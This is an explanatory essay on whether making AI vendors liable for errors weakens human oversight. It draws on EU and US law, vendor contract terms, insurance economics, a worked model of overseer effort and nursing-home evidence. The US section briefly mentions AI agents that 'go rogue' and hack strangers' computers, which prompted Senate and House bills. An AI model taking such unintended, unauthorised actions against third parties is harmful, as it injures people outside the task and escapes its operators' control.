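# Does making AI vendors liable weaken human oversight?

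## What shifting blame to a vendor means, and who pays now

Organisations that use AI systems for consequential work usually have a person check the output or step in when the system fails. This is commonly called human-in-the-loop oversight. Strictly, the term means that the person must approve each output before it takes effect, but it is more often used loosely to include someone who watches a running system and can stop it. When the system makes a mistake and that person misses it, the cost may fall on the overseer, who should have caught the error; on the deployer, the organisation using the system and often the overseer's employer; or on the vendor, the company that makes or sells the system. Many legislators and campaigners want vendors to pay more of it. One objection is that overseers who no longer bear any of the cost will check less, so a rule meant to make AI safer would weaken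 one of its safeguards.

### One missed tumour

Suppose a hospital radiologist reads chest scans with the help of an AI system. The system marks one scan clear, although a small tumour is visible. The radiologist has agreed with the system on nearly every scan that week, and approves this reading too. By the time another doctor finds the cancer, it has spread. The patient sues for $1 million.

The suit will probably name the radiologist. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. For professionals it ordinarily depends on negligence, so the patient has to prove that the radiologist took less care than a competent colleague would have, and that this caused the injury. Even if the patient wins, the radiologist might pay little of the award, because doctors generally pay premiums for insurance that covers it up to the policy's limit. But the radiologist still goes through months of litigation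 and has a mark on their professional record.

The hospital is the next target, and usually has more money. In most legal systems an employer is liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying the system without testing it on its own patients, or by giving radiologists only thirty seconds per scan. Blaming the software is unlikely to help. In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) recounts how Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer, and argued that the bot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline lost. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, much like a human employee. On that view, deployers would still pay much of the compensation, whether or not vendors were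 also liable.

The patient has no contract with the vendor but can still bring a product liability claim. In many places this liability is strict, meaning the patient doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless. The patient must still show that the product was defective. A system that misses one tumour in several hundred may not be defective if the vendor disclosed the miss rate and no reasonable design would have done better. The vendor can also argue that a trained person was there to catch such misses.

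Many courts would settle that argument by comparative fault, a rule that divides a loss between parties according to their share of the blame. Suppose the court assigns 30% of the blame to the radiologist and the hospital together and 70% to the vendor. The liability share, α, is the fraction of the loss that falls on the overseer's side. Here α is 0.3, so the radiologist and the hospital bear $300,000 and the vendor bears the remaining 1 − α, or $700,000.

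The α in a judgment can be very different from what the radiologist personally stands to lose. If the hospital and the insurers pay the $300,000, the radiologist already has almost no money of their own at risk, so a new rule that cut α to zero would affect the hospital's finances far more than the radiologist's. Any loss of vigilance (the attention and effort an overseer puts into finding the AI's errors) would then have to come mainly through the hospital, which might spend less on training, allow less time per scan or stop auditing approvals. The effect could be more direct for a doctor in solo practice with a large deductible, who oversees the AI and would also personally pay much of the judgment.

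### Liability, indemnity and blame

"Shifting blame to the vendor" can mean three different things, and arguments about it go wrong when people mix them.

Shifting legal liability changes whom an injured patient can force to pay. Legislatures and courts make these shifts, which apply even to people who never signed a contract.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's legal losses. If a vendor indemnifies a hospital and a patient successfully sues the hospital, the hospital is still liable, but the vendor reimburses it. If the hospital has instead agreed to indemnify the vendor, a statute that makes vendors liable to patients achieves little, because the hospital has to reimburse the vendor. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers (the companies building the most capable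 AI models) strictly liable and void any contract that forces others to indemnify them.

One party's insolvency can also undo a division of liability. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier models as products and authorise joint and several liability along the chain of companies behind a harmful model. This means the injured person may collect the full sum from any one liable party, and the parties settle their shares afterwards. If the vendor in the example has gone bankrupt, a hospital under joint and several liability pays the whole $1 million, although the court assigned only 30% of the liability to its side.

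Moral and reputational blame need not fall on whoever pays. Colleagues may hold a radiologist responsible for a missed tumour even if the vendor's insurer paid the compensation, and a licensing board can still open an inquiry. A company can also accept responsibility without owing anyone money. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a White House document that makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), but a patient cannot use it to claim compensation.

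The distinction matters because the claim about overseers rests on moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. The idea comes from insurance, where a company may worry that a fully covered policyholder will stop locking the door. Moral hazard can affect overseers only if they know the loss has moved and had something at stake before it did. A radiologist may not know about an indemnity in the hospital's purchasing contract, and may have had nothing at stake before it was signed. A vendor's public announcement that it "takes responsibility" might make users less careful even if no legal duty has moved.

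### Who pays in December 2026

Deployers and their insurers still tend to bear the loss from most wrong AI outputs. The European Union has enacted one large shift of liability towards vendors, a product liability law that applies from 9 December 2026, and a German court has held one vendor liable for what its AI wrote. In the United States, almost all the changes are proposals. Congress has bills and discussion drafts, and the administration has stated a preference. Commercial contracts have shifted significant costs to vendors, but mainly for copyright claims.

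In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright suits over the output, and to pay any judgment or settlement, provided the customer had used the built-in filters. In October, Google Cloud promised to cover claims about both its training data and generated output. OpenAI announced its Copyright Shield for ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform in November, and Anthropic added a similar indemnity to commercial terms that took effect in January 2024. These promises protect business customers rather than the public, and a customer who deliberately infringes or disables the safeguards can lose the cover.

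None of this helps the hospital, because its claim is about a missed tumour, not copyright. The standard terms have left the risk of wrong outputs with the customer. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms did not warrant that output would be accurate, and they generally limited liability to about what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's terms also made customers responsible for judging whether an output suited their use, including whether a human should review it. If a hospital spends $200,000 a year on such a service, a cap like this would limit recovery to about a fifth of the $1 million, and the hospital would first have to show that the vendor had broken the contract.

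Vendors often revise their standard terms, and a large buyer can negotiate better ones. A company that sells radiology software usually has its own contract with the hospital, which outsiders rarely see, so the published terms of general-purpose vendors are only a rough guide to what medical vendors accept. A liability cap in a contract with the hospital does not limit a claim by the patient, who never agreed to it.

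### Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024 to replace a 1985 law, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after the directive starts to apply, so systems already in hospitals stay under the old rules. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

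Under one provision, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. The patient in the example could therefore recover the full $1 million from the vendor of a defective system even if any competent radiologist would have spotted the tumour. The vendor might then recover part of it from the hospital, as far as national law allows. If the injured person was careless, however, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. The law therefore treats overseers whose inattention hurts a stranger very differently from those whose inattention hurts themselves, and the second group keeps a legal reason to watch as well as a physical one.

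The Directive covers only death, personal injury, and damage to private property and data. A firm that loses money because an AI agent got an order wrong has no claim under it and must rely on its contract or on national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, including claims against deployers. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an October 2026 podcast, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and described how incidents with AI agents had intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing before a commercial release. A law about products on the market does not easily cover harm that a model causes while its maker is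 still testing it.

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight directly and divides the duties between the provider of a high-risk system (in most cases the vendor) and the deployer that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, give them the support they need, use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it runs. In the hospital, the vendor would have to supply a system that the radiologist can realistically check, and the hospital would have to give the radiologist the training and authority to check it.

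Those duties are not yet in force. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Neither article gives an injured person a right to money, but both can indirectly affect who pays. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage in question, so a vendor might lose a lawsuit over a system that no one could properly oversee. A hospital that ignored Article 26 would give the patient's lawyer useful evidence of negligence. For roughly the next year and a half, though, European vendors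 of medical AI will face the new strict liability without the Act's duty to make their systems easy to oversee.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. Google had argued that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI output blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as Google's own expression. Google's liability could be large. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, and calculates that at more than 5 trillion searches a year, this would mean about 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure assumes that every search shows a summary.

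It is less clear how far the ruling applies to workplaces. Google both built and ran the system, so the court had no separate deployer to consider. The people reading the summaries were members of the public, who were neither employed nor trained to check them. A vendor that sells to hospitals can argue that its user is a specialist whom the hospital pays to question the system's output, an argument the German court did not have to consider. Schneier also discusses only what follows if the ruling holds.

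### The United States

Congress has passed no general law on who pays when an AI system makes a mistake, so most American cases fall under state tort law, the law of civil wrongs. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who owes damages when an AI agent goes rogue, or on how careful its developer has to be. These questions are hard partly because the developer and the user both shape a model's behaviour. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Some courts have begun to treat AI systems as products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a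 product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go forward but did not order the developer to pay.

The Trump administration favours developer liability, largely as a substitute for regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, both argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force warned developers to report incidents at once and remedy "any and all harm", but did not say what would happen if they failed to. Relying on lawsuits requires law that covers the harm, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported experts' doubts that US law covers rogue agents.

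Several senators want to fill the gap with a statute. At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, compared AI systems to any other product and said that their makers should answer for serious damage. But under his bill, as Roll Call describes it, AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced legislation under which both developers and operators of agents would face civil and criminal liability for hacking. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* likewise described the push as aimed at both makers and users. Recklessness is a higher bar than negligence. A radiologist who approved one bad reading after an honest look would fall well short of it, and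 the vendor might too.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked Congress at the same hearing to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers. He thought existing tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil suits. He was more doubtful about criminal law, because hacking statutes can require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for people.

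Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release via Targeted News Service) on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also emphasized damages claims by the people harmed. The draft deals with harm caused by developers' agents, so it focuses mainly on the vendor rather than the overseer.

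The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the current federal proposals on frontier models. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a package of safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers. Civil penalties go to the government and don't compensate people who are harmed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the later discussion draft added a liability regime, or at least made one prominent, under which developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also let a federal body require AI companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", so its sponsors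 do not rely on liability alone to preserve oversight. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

AI agents that hack computers prompted much of this autumn's activity, and the drafts reflect that. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer has taken an unintended action against a third party. It is much less clear that a model has done so when it produces a wrong reading that a radiologist reviews, agrees with and signs.

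An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, fits the hospital better. It would let federal and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary. Deployers would be liable in narrower circumstances, such as after substantially modifying the system. The definitions overlap, however. In the committee's section-by-section account, a deployer is anyone who uses or operates the product, developers included, and anyone who substantially modifies a product counts as a developer. A hospital that retrained the software on its own scans could therefore count as a developer. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, also has a separate title on "unconscionable liability limitations". The contract caps described above could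 weaken a liability statute if legislators left them alone.

Other measures spread the duty more widely or drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would create a duty of care, make both developers and deployers liable, and override state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. California's 2025 safety law for large developers, SB 53, requires them to publish safety protocols and transparency reports but does not make them liable for harm from their models. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, promoted it with the words "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

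A U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2081* (2025), could remove the vendor's liability in the radiologist's case entirely. Introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June, it would give a developer immunity from civil liability for its system's errors when a "learned professional" uses the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish its model specification and a model card (a technical description of the system, its tests and its limits), and give professionals clear documentation of known failure modes. It could lose the immunity if it failed to update those documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a material new failure, and that lapse caused the harm. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. The bill's findings justify the immunity by the professional's obligation to understand the tools they use. Under the bill, a vendor that had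 disclosed its system's weakness on small tumours and kept its documents current would owe the patient nothing, and α would be 1.

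## The case for keeping overseers liable

Senator Lummis's bill would set α at 1 whenever a vendor had disclosed its system's weaknesses and a professional missed the error anyway. The economic argument for such a rule starts from the fact that checking takes time and attention but is useful only when it prevents a harm. An overseer who would bear the whole harm has a reason to check whenever the check is worth the effort. An overseer who would bear only a fifth of the harm does the same work for a fifth of the benefit.

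### What insurance does to care

Liability insurance raises the same problem, because it shifts a loss away from the person who caused it, much as vendor liability would. In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell gives the example of a precaution that costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. An uninsured person takes the precaution because it cuts expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) by $3,000. If an insurer would pay the full $100,000 and cannot see whether the insured person took the precaution, that person gains nothing from it and keeps the $1,000. The insurer expects this and charges $10,000 for the cover.

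Partial cover can restore the incentive. With $60,000 of cover, the policyholder still stands to lose $40,000, so α is 0.4. The precaution costs $1,000 and lowers their expected loss by $1,200, so they take it and the insurer can charge $4,200. If α is below one third, the precaution saves the policyholder less than it costs. The court in the missed-tumour case assigned the radiologist and the hospital a share of 0.3. A person with that share who looked only at expected costs would skip the precaution.

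The problem disappears if the insurer can observe the precaution. It can then cut the premium by $3,000 for anyone who takes it, so even a fully insured person will. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyses this case separately from the one where the insurer cannot observe the precaution. Overseers mostly fall into the second case. Parra and Winter (2023) point out in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that an insurance policy can specify the number of fire extinguishers in a building, but not how much attention a driver must pay to the road. Vigilance over an AI system is similar. Software can record how long a radiologist kept a scan open, but not how carefully they looked at it. A vendor that took over the loss would struggle to make its cover depend on proper checking. The standard remedy in insurance, which Parra and Winter trace to a 1963 paper by Kenneth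 Arrow, is to leave the insured person with part of the loss.

Shavell thinks some writers assume too readily that liability insurance undermines care, because people who choose their own cover usually keep some of the risk when insurers can't monitor them. But he finds that when full cover is compulsory and insurers can't observe care, policyholders take no care. A statute that set α at zero would resemble that case, since the overseer would have no say in how much of the loss to keep. Even then, Shavell notes, a fully covered person has some reason to be careful if premiums rise after a claim.

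### A model of someone checking an AI

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems that advise a human decision-maker. In one example, a doctor receives a prediction about whether a patient has cancer and must decide whether to order an intensive treatment. Treating is the risky decision, because it may help a patient who has cancer but harms one who doesn't. Not treating is the safe decision and has a payoff of zero. Before the prediction, the patient is equally likely to have cancer or not.

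The model has five main parts:

- q is the AI's accuracy, the probability that its prediction is right. The vendor chooses q, and higher accuracy costs more to achieve.
- c is the harm done by treating a patient who has no cancer.
- v is the probability that treatment pays off in the "good" state. That is an odd name for having cancer, but it is the only state in which treatment can help.
- e is the doctor's checking effort, from 0 to 1. It equals the probability that the doctor finds out whether treatment would benefit this patient if they do have cancer. Nobody else can observe e, so no contract or court can require a particular level of it.
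- α is the doctor's liability share. The vendor bears 1 − α.

The vendor chooses q and a price, the doctor decides whether to buy, the AI makes its prediction, and the doctor then chooses how hard to check it. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the doctor treats if the AI predicts cancer, unless the check shows that treatment would be useless.

Suppose the AI predicts cancer. The prediction is wrong with probability 1 − q. The doctor avoids the harm only if the check shows that treatment would be useless anyway, which happens with probability e(1 − v). The expected harm is therefore (1 − q)[1 − e(1 − v)]c, and raising e reduces it at a rate of (1 − q)(1 − v)c. The doctor gets only the fraction α of that reduction, so they increase their effort until a little more would cost them as much as it saves:

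α(1 − q)(1 − v)c = marginal cost of effort

The left side rises with α and with the size of the harm, and falls as the AI becomes more accurate. When α is 0, the left side is 0 whatever the other numbers are. Effort is still a burden, so the doctor makes none.

For example, suppose c = 100, v = 0.5 and q = 0.9, and effort costs the doctor 10e². The marginal cost of effort is then 20e. The left side is α × 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5α, so e = α/4. Each row below shows the result of one prediction of cancer.

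| Doctor's liability share (α) | Effort (e) | Expected harm | Cost of effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 8.75 | 0.625 | 9.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 9.75 | 0.025 | 9.775 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A drop in vigilance matters more when the vigilance was preventing more harm. Removing the doctor's liability ends the checking completely but raises expected harm by only a seventh, from 8.75 to 10, because the fully liable doctor wasn't checking very hard and a successful check would have prevented only half of the harmful treatments.

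Accuracy has a similarly large effect on the overseer's effort. If accuracy (q) rises from 0.9 to 0.99, effort falls from 0.25 to 0.025 even with full liability. In the model, this is the right response, because checking a system is worth less when it is rarely wrong. Low effort therefore doesn't by itself show that an overseer's incentives are poor.

The model fits oversight imperfectly because the doctor's effort reveals whether treatment would be worthwhile, not whether the AI is wrong. Effort therefore prevents harm from a false prediction only by luck. When the AI predicts no cancer, the doctor never treats the patient. Checking could not change that decision, so the doctor makes no effort at any α. The radiologist who approved the missed tumour is in that position.

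The model comes closer to ordinary oversight if we let e be the probability that a check exposes a wrong prediction. Expected harm becomes (1 − q)(1 − e)c, and the condition for effort becomes α(1 − q)c = marginal cost. With the same numbers, effort is 0.5 at full liability, 0.1 at α = 0.2 and still 0 at α = 0. The main result still holds, but removing the overseer's liability now increases expected harm by more, doubling it from 5 to 10.

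### Why the vendor would still care about accuracy

In the model, a vendor who owes nothing for errors still has a reason to prevent them, because a doctor who has to pay for the AI's mistakes will pay less for an AI that makes many of them.

If L is the expected loss from errors and the doctor bears a share α of it, the most the doctor will pay for the AI is the cost of working without it, minus αL and the cost of checking. The vendor receives that price and pays its own share of the losses, (1 − α)L, plus the cost of building an accurate system. The two shares add up to L, so the vendor's profit falls by the whole expected loss, however the law divides it.

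Using the earlier numbers and counting only predictions of cancer, suppose the vendor can raise q from 0.9 to 0.95. If the doctor is fully liable, their cost per prediction, including effort, falls from 9.375 to about 4.84, so they would pay the vendor up to about 4.53 more for the better system. If the vendor is fully liable, the doctor doesn't check, and the vendor's expected payout falls from 10 to 5, so the improvement is worth 5 to the vendor. Vendor liability gives the vendor a slightly stronger incentive to improve the system, but only because the doctor no longer checks its predictions.

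Obidzinski and Oytana show that splitting the loss between the doctor and the vendor can also push the vendor to choose an accuracy below the social optimum. A more accurate AI leads the doctor to check less, and the vendor then pays for part of the extra harm.

Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that full user liability is best for an unbiased user, because the AI's accuracy and the user's effort then both reach the levels that minimise total cost. They note that Hay and Spier reached the same answer in 2005 for ordinary products that harm third parties, provided the consumer can pay. The result can fail for users who overrate the AI or cannot cover the loss. It also depends on the price changing with the expected loss. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the vendor is a monopolist who captures the AI's full value to the buyer, and that the buyer is also the person who does the checking. In a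 hospital, however, a purchasing department negotiates the price and a radiologist does the checking.

### Who argues for user responsibility

Few policy advocates cite this model, but some make a closely related argument about who can prevent harm at the lowest cost, a party economists call the least cost avoider. Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, used this idea in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review, to oppose the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act. The Senate bill would have made AI providers liable when someone used their tools to break securities law, unless the provider had taken reasonable preventive steps.

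Solowey argues that a broker or investment adviser using a general-purpose model is much better placed than the model's developer to prevent a violation, because the firm knows what it is trying to do and often has a compliance team. He says the same of individuals, since someone planning a specific trade can buy legal advice about it, while the developer would have to guard against every violation any user might commit. He also expects regulators and plaintiffs to pursue the developer because it has more money, so AI companies would regularly pay for their users' violations.

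Solowey concedes that a single, clearly liable party would make the legal system cheaper to run, but thinks the worse incentives would outweigh the saving. His argument is strongest where the user directs the tool towards something illegal, and weaker where the fault lies inside the model. A compliance team can tell that a trade is unlawful, but it may have no way of knowing that a model misreads a certain kind of filing. The developer may be able to find that flaw and fix it for every customer at once. Solowey offers no measurements of how carefully users check under either rule.

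Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, takes a position closer to the middle in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He doubts that users, including small businesses with no technical expertise, should bear every risk, and asks what should happen when a system fails in a way its user could not have foreseen. He would prefer vendors and customers to divide foreseeable losses by contract, and expects a vendor to take on much less of the risk for a hospital than for a florist. Customers with riskier uses would then keep more of the liability and, if the economic argument is right, have more reason to check. Ball also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who thinks that organisations cannot deploy powerful AI today unless a human takes on the legal responsibility, and that no society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

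### Overseers who never pay

All of this assumes that the overseer has something to lose, but an employer or insurer usually pays the damages, as in the missed-tumour case. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that doctors typically carry almost complete malpractice cover. Standard theory predicts instead that insurers who can't observe how careful policyholders are will make them pay part of each claim. Danzon argues that even careful doctors want protection because courts make mistakes about negligence, and that an insurer which shared the loss with the doctor would have less reason to fund a strong legal defence. Insurers pay most damages outside medicine too. Shavell calculates that they made about 93.5% of all tort liability payments in the United States in 1990.

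If the overseer's personal share of the loss, α, is already close to zero, moving the rest to the vendor can hardly reduce their effort further. Taken literally, the effort condition implies that employed overseers don't check at all. Many do, so concern for patients, professional pride or fear of losing their job must motivate some of the checking that liability motivates in the model.

Defenders of user liability can reply that it works through the employer. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm done by another whom it partly controls, among the remedies for people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. A hospital sets staffing, time per scan and discipline, so on this reading the hospital is the user in the model. α is its share of the loss, and e is the amount of checking that its staffing and rules produce. A law that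 shifted the loss to the vendor would then weaken oversight even if radiologists did not know about the law.

Passing the incentive down to the employee is harder. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give an example in which an accident causes $500,000 of harm. A careless employee has a 4% chance of causing one and a careful employee a 1% chance, but taking care costs the employee $2,000. Care saves $15,000 in expected harm, so a liable firm wants the employee to take it. The harshest penalty the firm can impose after an accident is to withhold the employee's entire pay, about $32,000. Lowering the chance of that loss by three percentage points is worth only about $970 to the employee, so they remain careless. Taking care would be worthwhile for them only if an accident cost them at least roughly $67,000.

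Polinsky and Shavell use the example to argue for some personal liability on top of the firm's. If the state could also fine the employee $100,000, the employee would take care. The firm would have to pay higher wages to compensate for the risk of a fine, but its total cost per worker would still fall from $50,000 to $38,000 because there would be fewer accidents. This is probably the best economic argument for holding individual overseers liable as well as their employers. But it assumes the firm can't see how careful its employees are. A hospital can have a second radiologist re-read a sample of approved scans, and can act on careless readings even if they hurt nobody. It can also give radiologists more time per scan, which makes checking easier without threatening anyone with a penalty.

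An employer may also avoid the incentive by using independent contractors instead of employees. Arlen and Macleod argue in *Beyond master-servant* that vicarious liability discourages organisations from controlling their workers directly, because it covers harm by employees but not by independent contractors. A hospital that bought scan readings from a contractor might face less liability and so have less reason to supervise how the contractor's staff used an AI system.

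### Does liability change what employers do?

A study of American nursing homes published in June 2026 provides some of the most direct evidence. During the pandemic, about 43 states gave nursing homes some form of immunity from COVID-related lawsuits by patients and families. Jill Horwitz, David Zingmond and colleagues examined staffing at 13,205 homes from 2018 to 2023, comparing changes in homes that gained immunity with changes in those that did not. According to UCLA Health's *Nursing home staffing declined in states that protected facilities*, immunity was associated with a 2.5% reduction in staffing, or almost eight hours a day for an average home. CIDRAP's *Nursing-home study finds reduced staffing in those in states giving them immunity* puts this at 5.2 minutes per resident if spread evenly. Certified nursing assistants, who provide most of the direct care, accounted for the drop,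 while registered nurses' hours did not change.

The researchers suggest that administrators had less reason to search for scarce and expensive staff once lawsuits were less of a threat. That fits the employer argument well, since administrators decide how many assistants to hire. But the effect was small given how much protection the laws offered. The study measured staffing rather than attentiveness, and it could not show whether residents received worse care. The pandemic also disrupted staffing everywhere, making it harder to isolate the effect of one law. HealthExec's *Connection uncovered between liability protections and downsizing decisions* cautions that a result confined to nursing assistants may not apply to hospitals.

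Earlier nursing-home research gives the employer argument weaker support. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of lawsuits against 1,465 homes in five large chains between 1998 and 2006. Homes that provided better care were less likely to be sued, but the relationship was weak and appeared on only five of ten quality measures. An employer has little financial reason to improve care if doing so barely lowers its risk of a lawsuit. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes a 2013 study that used regional differences in malpractice risk to test whether that risk changed behaviour. It found a small deterrent effect, concentrated in a subset of homes. The blog interprets the research as showing that tort law matters "only on the margins".

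Employers have insurance too, so liability affects them mainly if insurers pass the losses back. Insurers do this through experience rating, which bases a policyholder's premium on its past losses. WCIRB (2023), California's rating bureau for workers' compensation insurance, studied employers newly subject to experience rating. Three years after their first rating, their claim frequency had fallen 17% more than that of unrated employers of similar size in the same industries. Already-rated employers whose rating worsened enough to turn a discount into a surcharge became 5% less likely to have any claim by the third year, relative to other rated employers.

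Those figures count claims, and an employer can reduce claims without preventing injuries. Injured Workers Online's *Experience rating*, a critique of Ontario's system, argues that it rewards employers for suppressing claims and for handing dangerous jobs to temporary agencies. A deployer whose premiums depended on its recorded AI errors would be similarly tempted to discourage overseers from reporting the errors they find, rather than pay for more careful checking.

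## The case for making vendors pay

Holding overseers liable can make them more careful, but that helps only if more care would have prevented the harm. Supporters of vendor liability argue that it often wouldn't have, because the overseer had little control over the system. In those cases, they say, the vendor could have fixed the fault but had no financial reason to.

### Blame without control

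A car's crumple zone folds in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over what it did. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation rather than the person operating it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers and official reports stressed human error. But a pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

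The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At very steep angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to certification rules, under which an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, leaving only the pilot to blame if the handover goes badly.

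In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The safety driver was looking down, reportedly at a television show. Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

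These are selected cases, and Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. Blame doesn't always fall on the operator either. In Elish's counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians couldn't see the fault, and the manufacturer took the blame. The Uber driver is also harder to excuse than the control-room operators, because watching the road was the whole job.

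Still, the cases show a limit to the economic argument for user liability. A bigger penalty might have made the Uber driver look up, but it would not have given the operators at Three Mile Island a reading of the water level.

### Doctors who answer for the AI

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make a legal version of the argument. The term "liability sink" comes from the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision, and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. With the standard kind of system, however, the doctor can only accept the AI's recommendation or replace it with their own. Lawton and colleagues imagine a system that recommends insulin for a diabetic patient. The system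 may be less accurate for some ethnic groups, and the doctor may know nothing about the data behind it.

An injured patient has practical reasons to sue the doctor anyway. To win a product liability claim, the patient must find and prove a defect in opaque software, which requires expensive experts. In England and Wales, as of 2024, software apparently didn't count as a product unless it came with hardware. A doctor's negligence is easier to prove, and the employer can be made to pay, but only after the court finds the doctor at fault. The doctor could then try to recover some of the money from the developer, unless the developer's contract excluded that.

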